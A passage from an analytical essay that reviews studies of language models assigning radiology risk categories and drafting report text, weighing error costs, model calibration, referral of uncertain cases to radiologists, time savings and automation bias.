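To make a score reflect harm, multiply the frequency of each mistake by how bad it is and add up the results:

expected cost = sum over all i and j of P(i) × P(j given i) × C(i,j)

Here P(i) is the share of reports whose true category is i, P(j given i) is the share of those reports that the system assigns to category j, and C(i,j) is the cost of that assignment, which is zero when j = i.

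Suppose two systems are each 90% accurate on 1,000 breast reports. All 100 of System A's errors swap categories 1 and 2. System B makes 80 of those swaps and also reads 20 category 4 reports as category 2. The swaps don't alter anyone's care, so they cost 0. If a cancelled biopsy costs 100 units, System A's expected cost is 0 and System B's is 2 units per report (0.02 × 100), or 2,000 for the batch. System A would still be safer if it made 300 such swaps. At the 34% cancer rate that Kaplan and Aydemir cite for category 4, about seven of the 20 women whose reports System B misread would have a cancer that nobody biopsied.

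If every wrong category costs 1, the formula measures accuracy. Weighted kappa bases costs on the distance between categories, which is a poor substitute for the clinical consequences of an error. With the common quadratic weights, reading a 4 as a 3 costs 1, the same as reading a 2 as a 1, although only the first mistake cancels a biopsy. Reading a 2 as a 5 costs 9 and reading it as a 4 costs 4, although both send the woman for a biopsy.

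Two real models came close to the imaginary pair. In the 2023 prostate test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Bard were equally accurate. Radiologists had placed 39 of the 100 men in the high-suspicion categories, 4 and 5. GPT-3.5 moved three of these men down to category 3, while Bard moved 16. Some men in category 3 have a biopsy anyway, so not all 16 would have missed one, but the accuracy scores did not show this difference between the models.

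### The 2024 BI-RADS study

*BI-RADS Category Assignments by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google Bard* (2024), by Cozzi, Pinker and colleagues, was an early attempt to count errors by their consequences. The models it tested are now outdated, but its method is still useful. The team collected 2,400 reports of mammography, ultrasound and MRI, 800 each in Italian, English and Dutch. Breast radiologists and the three models received only the findings and assigned each report a BI-RADS category, which the team compared with the original radiologist's.

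| Reader | AC1 | Changes in management | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing radiologists | 0.91 | 118 (4.9%) | 37 (1.5%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 435 (18.1%) | 255 (10.6%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 573 (23.9%) | 344 (14.3%) |
| Bard | 0.42 | 611 (25.5%) | 435 (18.1%) |

Cozzi and colleagues sorted the categories into four groups by what happens next: 0; 1 and 2; 3; and 4 and 5. They counted a change in management only if the new category fell in a different group from the original, so changing a 2 to a 1 did not count. A change was harmful if it would have made the woman's management worse. Of the changes in management, 31% of the radiologists' were harmful, compared with 59% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also departed from the original category more often.

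The 10.6% figure includes both upgrades and downgrades, so it is not a rate of missed biopsies. It was measured against the original radiologist's category, not a biopsy result.

A clinic should expect a different rate of harmful changes from the one in the study. According to *LLMs BI-RADS categorisations can negatively affect patients*, a news summary of the study, the team balanced the reports across categories and types of imaging and left out categories 0 and 6. A screening service has a very different mix. If "balanced" means equal numbers in categories 1 to 5, and 5% of the clinic's reports fall in categories 3 to 5, the clinic's rate could range from about 0.9%, if all GPT-4's harmful changes were in those three categories, to about 25%, if they were all in categories 1 and 2. The actual rate is presumably between these, but calculating it requires the error rate for each category.

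Cozzi said in AuntMinnie's *Large language models underperform in breast imaging* that "we cannot use large language models as a medical device," but he was convinced that this would eventually become possible, given a standard and reliable way of developing the models. His verdict was fair for the three models he had tested, since even GPT-4 made about seven times as many harmful changes as radiologists who read the same text. These were general public chatbots with no special training for the task. Cozzi explained in RSNA's *GPT-4, Google Gemini Fall Short in Breast Imaging Classification* that such tools needed testing because patients and doctors outside radiology might turn to them for a second opinion.

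### What newer models improved on coronary reports

The coronary study by Rong and colleagues, published in October 2026, gives a clearer view of progress because it tested an older model and two newer ones on the same 2,100 reports with the same brief prompt. The tests took place in October and November 2025. Each of the seven CAD-RADS categories had 300 reports, so 900 were high-risk (categories 4A, 4B and 5, meaning severe narrowing or a blocked artery). The last two columns of the table count reports that a model moved between four groups: category 0, categories 1 and 2, category 3, and the high-risk categories.

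| Model | Accuracy | High-risk reports lowered to 3 or below | Moved to a higher group | Moved to a lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 53.6% | 127 (14.1%) | 128 | 161 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 80.2% | 37 (4.1%) | 22 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 23 (2.6%) | 78 | 28 |

That is a large reduction in the errors most likely to delay treatment. The two newer models ran in reasoning mode and ChatGPT-4o did not, so reasoning mode may explain part of the gain.

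DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than ChatGPT-5, but it moved 106 reports to a different group, against ChatGPT-5's 59. Most of ChatGPT-5's errors confused the high-risk categories with one another. The better model for a hospital therefore depends on its costs. If moving a patient to a lower group is k times as bad as moving one to a higher group, DeepSeek-R1's total is 78 + 28k and ChatGPT-5's is 22 + 37k. DeepSeek-R1 is the better choice only if k is above about six. (A hospital should first adjust the counts for its own mix of cases.)

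The number of worst errors hardly changed. ChatGPT-4o lowered six high-risk reports to category 1 or 2, which mean narrowing of less than 50%. ChatGPT-5 did this to four and DeepSeek-R1 to seven. These numbers are small, but almost all the improvement was in reports that ChatGPT-4o had lowered only to category 3.

Unclear reports can't explain much of the remaining error. Two radiologists who read the same text gave the same category to 2,088 of the 2,100 reports, an AC1 of 0.987. The AC1 between DeepSeek-R1 and the reference standard was 0.797. Rong and colleagues had excluded reports with incomplete descriptions of the narrowing, which must have helped the radiologists agree but should have helped the models too. The brief prompt, which left out the CAD-RADS rules, is a more likely cause.

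The team also checked the radiologists' ratings of the downgraded patients against invasive angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries through a catheter. Of the 127 patients ChatGPT-4o downgraded, 65 had angiography within three months, and it supported the radiologists' high-risk category in 56 (86%). The proportions were similar for ChatGPT-5 (11 of 13) and DeepSeek-R1 (6 of 7). Doctors choose which patients have angiography, so the 86% may not hold for the other 62. Even if all 62 had milder disease, ChatGPT-4o would have been wrong about 44% of the patients it downgraded, and if none did, it would have been wrong about 93%.

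Rong and colleagues conclude that such models might fill in missing categories for research databases and registries, with periodic checks on samples, but should not replace a category a radiologist has assigned or decide a patient's care.

### The objection that radiologists make mistakes too

Rejecting a model for its errors is unfair if the radiologists it would assist make as many. Many studies cannot compare the two, because they use the radiologist's own category as the reference standard, so the radiologist scores 100% by definition. The BI-RADS and CAD-RADS studies avoided this by having other radiologists read the same text. But radiologists normally work from images, and they disagree much more when they do. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), three radiologists who read mammograms matched the reference BI-RADS category in only 57% to 67% of cases.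 They scored 85% to 90% on whether the woman needed a biopsy, which suggests that many of their category errors would not have changed her care.

On simple extraction, the best models are already close to people. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, tested how accurately models and human coders could identify from 300 reports whether cancer had spread to particular parts of the body. Human coders were 98.4% accurate and the best model, gpt-oss:120b, was 97.6%. All the models were close enough to human accuracy to count as no worse, by a margin the researchers had set in advance. However, the answer was "no" for 93% of the items, which makes high accuracy easy to reach, and the overall figure counts a missed metastasis and an invented one equally.

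A good way to test the objection is to score the original reports and the models against the same independent standard. Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports*, using 390 ovarian masses seen at a Chinese hospital in the first half of 2025. O-RADS is the RADS system for the ovaries, and category 5 is its highest level of risk. Two senior radiologists assigned the reference categories from the text of the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. Measured against these reference categories, the categories in the original reports were 87.7% accurate.

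When the prompt included the O-RADS rules, seven of eight recent models beat the original reports. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 95.9% accurate. But all eight did worse than the original reports on category 5.

| Source of the category | Errors on all 390 masses | Errors on the 121 category 5 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 48 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the rules in its prompt | 16 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, with a program applying the rules | 3 | 1 |

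GPT-5.6 Sol made a third as many errors as the people who wrote the reports, but six times as many on the masses most likely to be cancer. The report writers' errors were mostly upgrades, which can lead to unnecessary treatment. That is harmful, but most people would consider overlooking a likely cancer worse. A hospital that chose the model for its overall accuracy could therefore have made its patients worse off.

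The last row of the table shows better results. Tan and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash extract the features of each mass, such as solid parts and irregular walls, and then had an ordinary program apply the rules, as Rong and colleagues had suggested for coronary reports. This removed nearly all the unnecessary upgrades without adding errors in category 5. One of the three remaining errors was serious, because the system missed the signs of fluid in the abdomen and lowered a category 5 mass to category 3.

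The comparison may be somewhat harsh on the original reports. The radiologists who set the reference standard saw only the text, without blood tests or pathology results. The original doctors had seen the scan and may have known about a raised tumour marker, so some of their "upgrades" may have rested on facts they didn't write down. The study also comes from a single hospital. Still, it answers the objection better than most. Compared with the human baseline, the Gemini system looks excellent, but real doubts remain about the other system.

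Models can also find people's mistakes. In the error-detection test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 identified the exact type of error in real reports more often than senior radiologists did. That is a good reason to use a model to check reports, but weak evidence on whether the model should assign categories.

### Who decides what an error costs

Somebody has to choose the costs C(i,j), and researchers often do so implicitly. Rong and colleagues, for example, put categories 4A, 4B and 5 in one group, which in effect set the cost of confusing them with one another to zero. But 4B includes severe narrowing in all three main arteries, and a cardiologist might not agree that mistaking it for 4A has no cost.

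A threshold for action also implies a cost. Suppose that doctors recommend a biopsy once the chance of cancer exceeds t. At exactly that chance, the expected costs of the two possible mistakes are equal:

t × cost of leaving a cancer = (1 − t) × cost of an unnecessary biopsy

If the biopsy threshold t is 2%, the upper limit of BI-RADS category 3, leaving a cancer unbiopsied must be 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Women in category 3 return for another scan in six months, so the harm comes mostly from the delay. Someone who thinks 49 is too high should want a higher threshold. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) cites Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper on thresholds for this approach, in which the decision to act depends on both the probability of disease and the consequences of acting or not acting.

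The people who set the threshold may not be the ones harmed by a bad choice. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical patient with chest pain whose doctor asks an insurer to pay for a CT scan. A model gives a 70% chance that the cause is one of two harmless conditions and a 30% chance that it is one of three dangerous ones, which makes the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days about 5.6%. If the request lists only the harmless conditions and the insurer's software rescales their probabilities to total 100%, the calculated risk falls to 0.1%. The insurer then refuses the scan and saves the price of it, while the patient bears the consequences.

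Reasonable people can also disagree about whether it is worse to score a lesion too high or too low. In *Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction*, GPT-4o raised 22 of 25 prostate lesions from an expert's category 3 to category 4 or 5, mainly because the reports described the contrast-enhanced images vaguely or not at all. A urologist who mostly fears missing a cancer might tolerate the higher scores, but a patient who has already had two negative biopsies probably wouldn't.

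No single weighting of errors will suit every hospital, so researchers should publish the full table of true against assigned categories and let each hospital apply its own weights. The table takes up half a page, and without it readers can't distinguish between systems that make the same number of errors with different consequences, such as Systems A and B.

### Confident mistakes

A mistake does less harm if somebody catches it, and a system could help by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 34 models do this, using 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

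They measured confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how consistent the answers were. They called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80. The table gives averages over all 34 models for four of the six conditions they tested.

| Help given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
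| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| One search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's note supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search made the models slightly more accurate than the single search did, but also more likely to make confident, dangerous mistakes. Compared with no help, it increased dangerous overconfidence in 18 of the 34 models and reduced it in 14.

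"Diverge" in the title is a little strong, because the most accurate condition was also by far the safest. The rankings by accuracy and by safety differed only among methods with similar accuracy. The margins of error for the two kinds of search overlap widely.

More worryingly, the models were still highly confident when they made high-risk errors. Without help, their average confidence was 94.9% when they were right and 87.8% when they made a high-risk error. With the multi-step search, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. More accurate models were no less confident about the questions they got wrong.

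Exam questions with four or five options are quite unlike radiology reports, and consistency only roughly approximates the probability of being right. Wind and colleagues tested only models that a hospital could run itself, some of them tiny, and none of the leading proprietary ones. The clinician who wrote the notes knew the answers, so the last row is an upper limit that no hospital could expect to reach.

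Some newer proprietary models may estimate their own reliability better. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, asked models to state their confidence on medical questions. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third for accuracy and first for calibration. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, larger models were better calibrated. Developers can evidently improve calibration, but a hospital can't infer it from a model's accuracy.

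### Referring uncertain reports to a person

If a system's confidence tracks its accuracy, a hospital can let it handle the reports where its confidence is high and refer the rest to a radiologist. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's "reject option", a rule for trading off errors against unanswered cases, and mentions a version for mammography that divides cases between the model and radiologists in this way.

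Suppose a system makes 100 errors on 1,000 reports, and the hospital sends radiologists the 200 reports the system is least sure about. If the system were always less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, all 100 errors would be among those 200, and the other 800 answers would be right. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 200 would contain only about 20 of the errors. The remaining 800 answers would still be about 90% accurate, the same as before, even though radiologists had to read 200 reports.

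The models that Wind and colleagues tested were close to the second case. Without help, about two thirds of their high-risk errors had a confidence of at least 0.80, so a rule that referred everything below 0.80 would have missed them. With the multi-step search, the rule would have missed nearly four fifths.

Asking several models the same question and referring cases where they disagree catches only some errors. Wind and colleagues formed four groups of three models. Without help, the groups' majority answers were wrong on about 17% of questions, and all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9%. Accepting unanimous answers would therefore have let through about a third of the groups' errors.

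A model's confidence in a category can also be a poor guide to the risk of cancer. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical breast lesion to which a model assigns a 70% chance of being category 3 and a 30% chance of being category 4A. Suppose that 1% of lesions truly in category 3 are cancer, and 6% of those in 4A. The chance of cancer is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6%, or 2.5%, which is above the 2% limit for category 3 even though category 3 is the most likely answer. With these numbers, the probability of category 3 would have to be at least 80% for the risk to be 2% or lower.

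They warn against relabelling such a lesion 4A, because a BI-RADS category is an assessment of images, not a range of calculated risk. Sending it to a radiologist seems sensible. More generally, a hospital can use the model's probabilities to calculate the expected cost of assigning each category, and refer the report if even the lowest exceeds the cost of a radiologist's time.

A rule that refers cases based on a model's confidence works only if the probabilities are right for the categories that matter most. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises evidence that confidence can look well calibrated on average but be badly off for under-represented conditions, where a referral rule then does harm. It also cites studies in which models rarely declined to answer when it mattered clinically. The most harmful errors are often in rare categories, so a hospital should check calibration for each category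 rather than rely on one overall figure.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for missing facts from handing the case to a clinician. Some uncertain reports need more information rather than a different reader. For example, the radiologist who wrote one of the vague prostate reports that misled GPT-4o might be able to supply the missing description in a sentence.

Referral can also change how clinicians behave. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose treatments for simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers assumed that potentially harmful predictions could be identified, withheld them, and told the clinicians that the AI had abstained. This reduced the overall damage from relying on bad advice, but the clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that needed treatment. If radiologists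 reacted to referred breast reports in the same way, total errors could fall while more women went without a necessary biopsy.

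## Whether checking an output takes less work than doing the task

The fifth premise is that clinicians do better with the output than without it. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for all of it, including any part that a model drafted. Whether a drafting tool helps therefore depends largely on how long the radiologist takes to check a draft and how many mistakes they miss. In experiments outside routine care, drafts saved the most time on long texts and sometimes made short ones take longer. In other experiments, radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions.

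### The break-even condition

A draft saves time only if:

reading time + (chance that it needs correcting × time to correct it) < time to write the text

Reading includes comparing the draft with its source. Any time the radiologist spends waiting for the draft also counts on the left-hand side.

Suppose a short Impression takes 25 seconds to dictate, checking a draft against the Findings takes 15 seconds, and half of all drafts need a correction that takes another 15. Using drafts then takes 22.5 seconds on average, a saving of 2.5 seconds. If 70% of drafts need correcting, the average rises to 25.5 seconds and dictating is faster. Drafts can save more time on a full CT report. If the report takes five minutes to dictate and two minutes to check, a draft that needs a minute of corrections still saves two minutes.

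When the output is a single category, a model saves the radiologist almost no time. Saying "BI-RADS 4A" takes about two seconds. The work is in deciding on 4A, and a radiologist who checks the model's category properly has to make that decision anyway. A model could still improve accuracy by catching a slip.

### What the impression-editing study measured

In one study, radiologists changed more words in Impressions drafted by a model than in those written by radiologists, and they may also have taken longer. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, published in September 2024, a San Francisco team fine-tuned T5, an open-source model older than ChatGPT. Five chest radiologists then reviewed 60 chest CT reports without the images and could edit freely. The model had written the Impression in 40 of the reports, and the original radiologist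 had written it in the other 20. On average, the reviewers spent 18.29 seconds and changed 12.32 words when editing a generated Impression, compared with 12.20 seconds and 5.74 words for an original one. The difference in words was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not (p = 0.13).

We can't tell from these figures whether a draft saves time, because nobody in the study wrote an Impression. The baseline was a specialist's finished Impression, which a colleague then touched up. Eighteen seconds may be more or less than it takes to compose and dictate 30 or 40 words. The team acknowledged that it had not measured time savings, and that doing so would mean building the model into the dictation software. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026), a review of 101 studies, lists this one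 as evidence that AI increased editing time, but the study shows only that the model's drafts needed more repair than a specialist's.

The 12-second baseline is also suspiciously short. That is hardly enough time to read the Findings of a chest CT and compare them with the Impression, so either the timing excluded some of the reading or the radiologists did not check thoroughly.

When the original Impression had no more than 27 words, the reviewers spent 21.7 seconds editing the model's version and changed 15 words. When the original had 46 or more, they spent 16.6 seconds and changed eight. The model's drafts therefore took longer to edit for the Impressions that are quickest to write, perhaps because the model tended to include details that radiologists leave out. Editing time also varied by type of case. For emergencies, the model's drafts took no longer to edit than a colleague's text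 (10.9 seconds against 11.6). For a mixed group that included lung nodules and scarring of the lungs, they took 23.6 seconds against 9.2. Each group had only nine to 16 generated Impressions, so this is weak evidence at best, but a department might reasonably use the model to draft Impressions for some examinations and not others.

### Working with and without a model

Four other experiments did compare people working with a model's output and without it.

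Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had one radiologist and two residents report 20 chest CT scans, starting either from the usual template for a normal scan or from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting findings from the real reports into the template, and added one to three errors to half of them.

In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists typed reports on 50 chest X-rays twice, once with and once without suggested sentence completions from RaDialog, a model that takes both images and text.

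In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave six radiologists the written findings of 500 brain scans and asked for the diagnoses. Six weeks later, the same radiologists repeated the cases with the diagnoses and reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025.

The only randomised trial among the four studies was in ophthalmology, not radiology. For *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) assigned eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital to write with or without drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In February and March 2025, 17 of them wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients.

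| Experiment | Task | Without the model | With the model | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT report from images | 573 s | 435 s | 0.003 |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | Chest X-ray report from images | 114 s | 105 s | 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Brain diagnoses from written findings | 61 s | 53 s | <0.001 |
| Takayama and colleagues | Discharge summary | about 446 s | about 387 s | 0.18 |
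| Takayama and colleagues | Referral letter | about 170 s | about 223 s | 0.08 |

The results roughly follow the break-even condition. The largest saving was on the longest task, and the Kyoto doctors seem to have saved a minute on the long document but lost most of a minute on the short one. But neither Kyoto result is statistically significant, and the true effect on the summaries could be anywhere from a saving of 151 seconds to a loss of 32 seconds.

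Takayama and colleagues suspect that the referral drafts were slow to use because doctors had to adapt a rigid template to their own preferences. The order of the tasks may also have contributed, because every doctor wrote the referral straight after the summary for the same patient, so those working without drafts already knew what they wanted to say. A radiologist who has just dictated the Findings is in much the same position when starting the Impression.

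The chest X-ray result gives less support than it seems to for the idea that long texts benefit more from a model. Pellegrini and colleagues divided the reports into two groups by how long each had taken without the model. With the model, reports in the slow group took 18% less time and those in the fast group took 13% longer. If a radiologist happened to be slow on a report, it would land in the slow group and would probably go faster on the other reading even if the tool were useless, so some of the pattern must be an artefact of the grouping. The study also timed only the period from the first keystroke to the last, and the radiologists typed their reports, whereas many normally dictate.

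One of the three X-ray readers became 27% faster with the tool and another became 9% slower, though the slowdown could be chance. The reader who slowed down accepted 41% of the suggestions, while the other two accepted about two thirds. That reader still rated the tool four out of five for improving writing speed, so a hospital should time its radiologists rather than ask them whether they feel faster.

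In the brain MRI study, the gain in accuracy was more impressive than the gain in time. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, with the largest improvement among junior radiologists. The radiologists also saved eight seconds a case, but practice may explain some of that, because they all worked alone first and with the model second. Wang and colleagues estimate that eight seconds a case would add up to 33 hours a year for each radiologist. To save that much, each would have to read nearly 15,000 brain scans a year, or about 60 every working day. The radiologists also worked only from text. Interpreting the actual scan would take much longer than a minute, and the model would not shorten that work.

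The Kyoto drafts improved quality too. Ophthalmologists who did not know who had produced each document gave the edited drafts 7.8 out of 10 for summaries and 8.0 for referrals, compared with 6.9 and 6.8 for documents that doctors had written alone and 6.0 and 5.3 for unedited drafts. Only one expert marked each case, and the department had helped to develop the drafting software, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, a hospital might accept a slower referral letter if it was clearly better, so the fifth premise can hold even if no time is saved.

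### Automation bias

People tend to favour suggestions from automated systems, even over their own judgement or contrary evidence. This tendency, called automation bias, matters because checking protects patients only if the radiologist is willing and able to disagree with the model's output.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that they were told an AI system had suggested. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

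| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they are measured against accuracy with right suggestions, which presumably helped, rather than against unaided accuracy. In another study, three radiologists matched the reference category on only 57% to 67% of mammograms. If unaided accuracy was about 60% here, wrong suggestions would have lowered the very experienced radiologists' accuracy by about 15 percentage points rather than 37, but the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy would still have fallen by about 40.

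A more recent experiment used a commercial AI system and did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI's prompts. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time. On cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

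So the readers could dismiss a false alarm, but the absence of a prompt falsely reassured them. If drafted text has the same effect, omissions are the most worrying errors. A false alarm can still mislead a less experienced reader. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated the same share unremarkable either way.

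The experiment closest to report classification is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). In it, 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast reports as text, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that was either sensible or badly wrong. With a wrong estimate, residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45% of cases, down from 77%. On the malignant cases they fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years hardly changed (91% and 89%). But the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, which someone who knows the subject can easily spot, and a draft that changed a BI-RADS category from 4B to 4A would be a harder test.

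Experience may not always protect readers from bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study in which computer-aided detection slightly raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers but lowered that of the six best by 0.145. It also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced accuracy by about the same amount whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. Part of the problem may therefore be relying on advice from any source. Senior radiologists who check residents' drafts in teaching hospitals presumably miss some errors for the same reason.

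Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. A radiologist who distrusts and rewrites every draft avoids the model's errors, but the model only adds to their reading.

### The dilemma

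If radiologists check every draft fully, they may save no time. If they check lightly, errors get through.

Suppose a radiologist working alone takes 25 seconds to write an Impression and makes a serious error in 1% of them, while 5% of a model's drafts contain one. A careful check of the draft takes 22 seconds and catches 90% of these errors, so 0.5% of reports still contain one. That halves the radiologist's error rate but saves only three seconds per report. A quick check takes eight seconds and catches half of the errors, so 2.5% of reports still contain one. That saves 17 seconds per report but lets through two and a half times as many serious errors as the radiologist makes working alone.

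The dilemma depends on the quality of the drafts. If e is the share of drafts with a serious error and c is the share of those errors that the radiologist catches, then e × (1 − c) of the drafts still have a serious error after the check. With these numbers, the quick check becomes as safe as writing alone once e falls to 2%. Better models will therefore weaken the dilemma, though perhaps by less than if c stayed constant. A radiologist who has seen 500 good drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, which may lower c.

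It also depends on which part of the task takes the most time. If composing and dictating take most of it, a draft can save much of that time even when the radiologist checks every line. This is probably why the chest CT drafts did well. The 30 reports that began as drafts ended up with about eight clinically significant errors, and the 29 that began from a template had about 11, even though half the drafts contained planted errors. This is evidence against the dilemma for long reports. But with only three readers and so few errors, the study cannot rule out a moderate increase in errors, and real drafts may contain subtler mistakes than those GPT-4 planted. Four of the seven authors also work for a2z Radiology AI. The dilemma is most serious when the work is nearly all judgement, as in choosing a BI-RADS category.

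In the brain MRI study, radiologists using DeepSeek-R1 changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 correctly and 24 wrongly. Accuracy improved overall, but not for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The model sometimes mistook it for a different kind of bleed, and Wang and colleagues think junior radiologists may have copied the mistake.

### Showing the source of each statement

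Showing the supporting sentence from the Findings beside each statement in a drafted Impression could make full checking faster. The radiologist could then check "enlarging left adrenal nodule" without searching the Findings for it. Unsupported statements should be easy to spot, since they would have no sentence beside them.

Attaching a source to each statement in the draft would do little against omissions, because an omitted finding has no statement to attach a source to. The software could instead mark every finding that the Impression doesn't mention. But a good Impression leaves out most of the Findings, so most marks would be useless, and each takes time to dismiss. In Chen's mammography experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

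None of these experiments tested source highlighting. Acosta and colleagues came closest, with software that highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. This highlighting helps a reader find a false statement, but if the draft missed a tumour, it would contain a normal sentence with no highlight. Chen's eye-tracking results suggest that readers might then give that sentence even less attention.

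Dratsch's other proposed remedies, according to RSNA, include showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities would help only if the model was less confident when it was wrong, but the models Wind and colleagues tested were often highly confident in their dangerous errors.

### Using the model as a second reader

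Another reply is to have the radiologist write the report first and the model check it for mistakes. The radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the model's, which should reduce automation bias. This gives up the time saving in return for fewer errors.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, showed 19 veterinary radiologists an AI's findings on X-rays either at the start or after they had made a provisional decision. Those who decided first found the AI less useful and agreed with it less often, so they accepted less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice.

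Reading a case before seeing the AI's output doesn't entirely remove the bias towards that output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms without AI and then saw its output. They changed some BI-RADS categories because the output showed something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI.

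A language model used as a second reader is useful only if it finds the errors. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made 1,024 versions of 256 reports, each with one planted error. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 (the April 2025 version) flagged 66.5% of these versions as containing an error, and Llama 3.3 flagged 54.0%. GPT-4.1 detected 72% to 85% of inappropriate recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34% to 48% of physically impossible findings such as "metal calcifications".

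The paper's title is a little harsh, because some of the planted errors may have been impossible to detect from the text. In one example, the researchers moved a lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left. If the report gives the side only once, only someone with the image could detect the error. A text model used as a second reader can find contradictions and implausible statements, but it cannot check the report against the scan. The test also had no error-free reports, so it could not measure false alarms, and a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

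Qwen3 did much better on real errors in the test by Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied brain MRI). It caught nearly all of them and raised only about 51 alarms per 1,000 reports, most of them correct. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to resolve, the radiologist spends an average of 1.5 seconds per report. That is little time to spend on catching a left-right mix-up, especially since the same team reports that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors when they double-check reports by hand. Having a model draft Impressions and categories saves little time anyway, so it is probably more useful there as a second reader.

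### What the reporting software has to do

When a draft saves only a few seconds, a small inconvenience can cancel the benefit. A radiologist who has to copy the Findings into a separate window, wait, and paste the answer back could easily lose more than the eight seconds saved in the brain MRI study. The draft has to appear in the dictation software, where the radiologist would otherwise start speaking. Pellegrini and colleagues built their X-ray tool on this principle. It showed suggestions in pale grey within a second, and users could press Tab to accept one or keep typing to ignore it. The tool made a suggestion only when the model's confidence was above 0.5.

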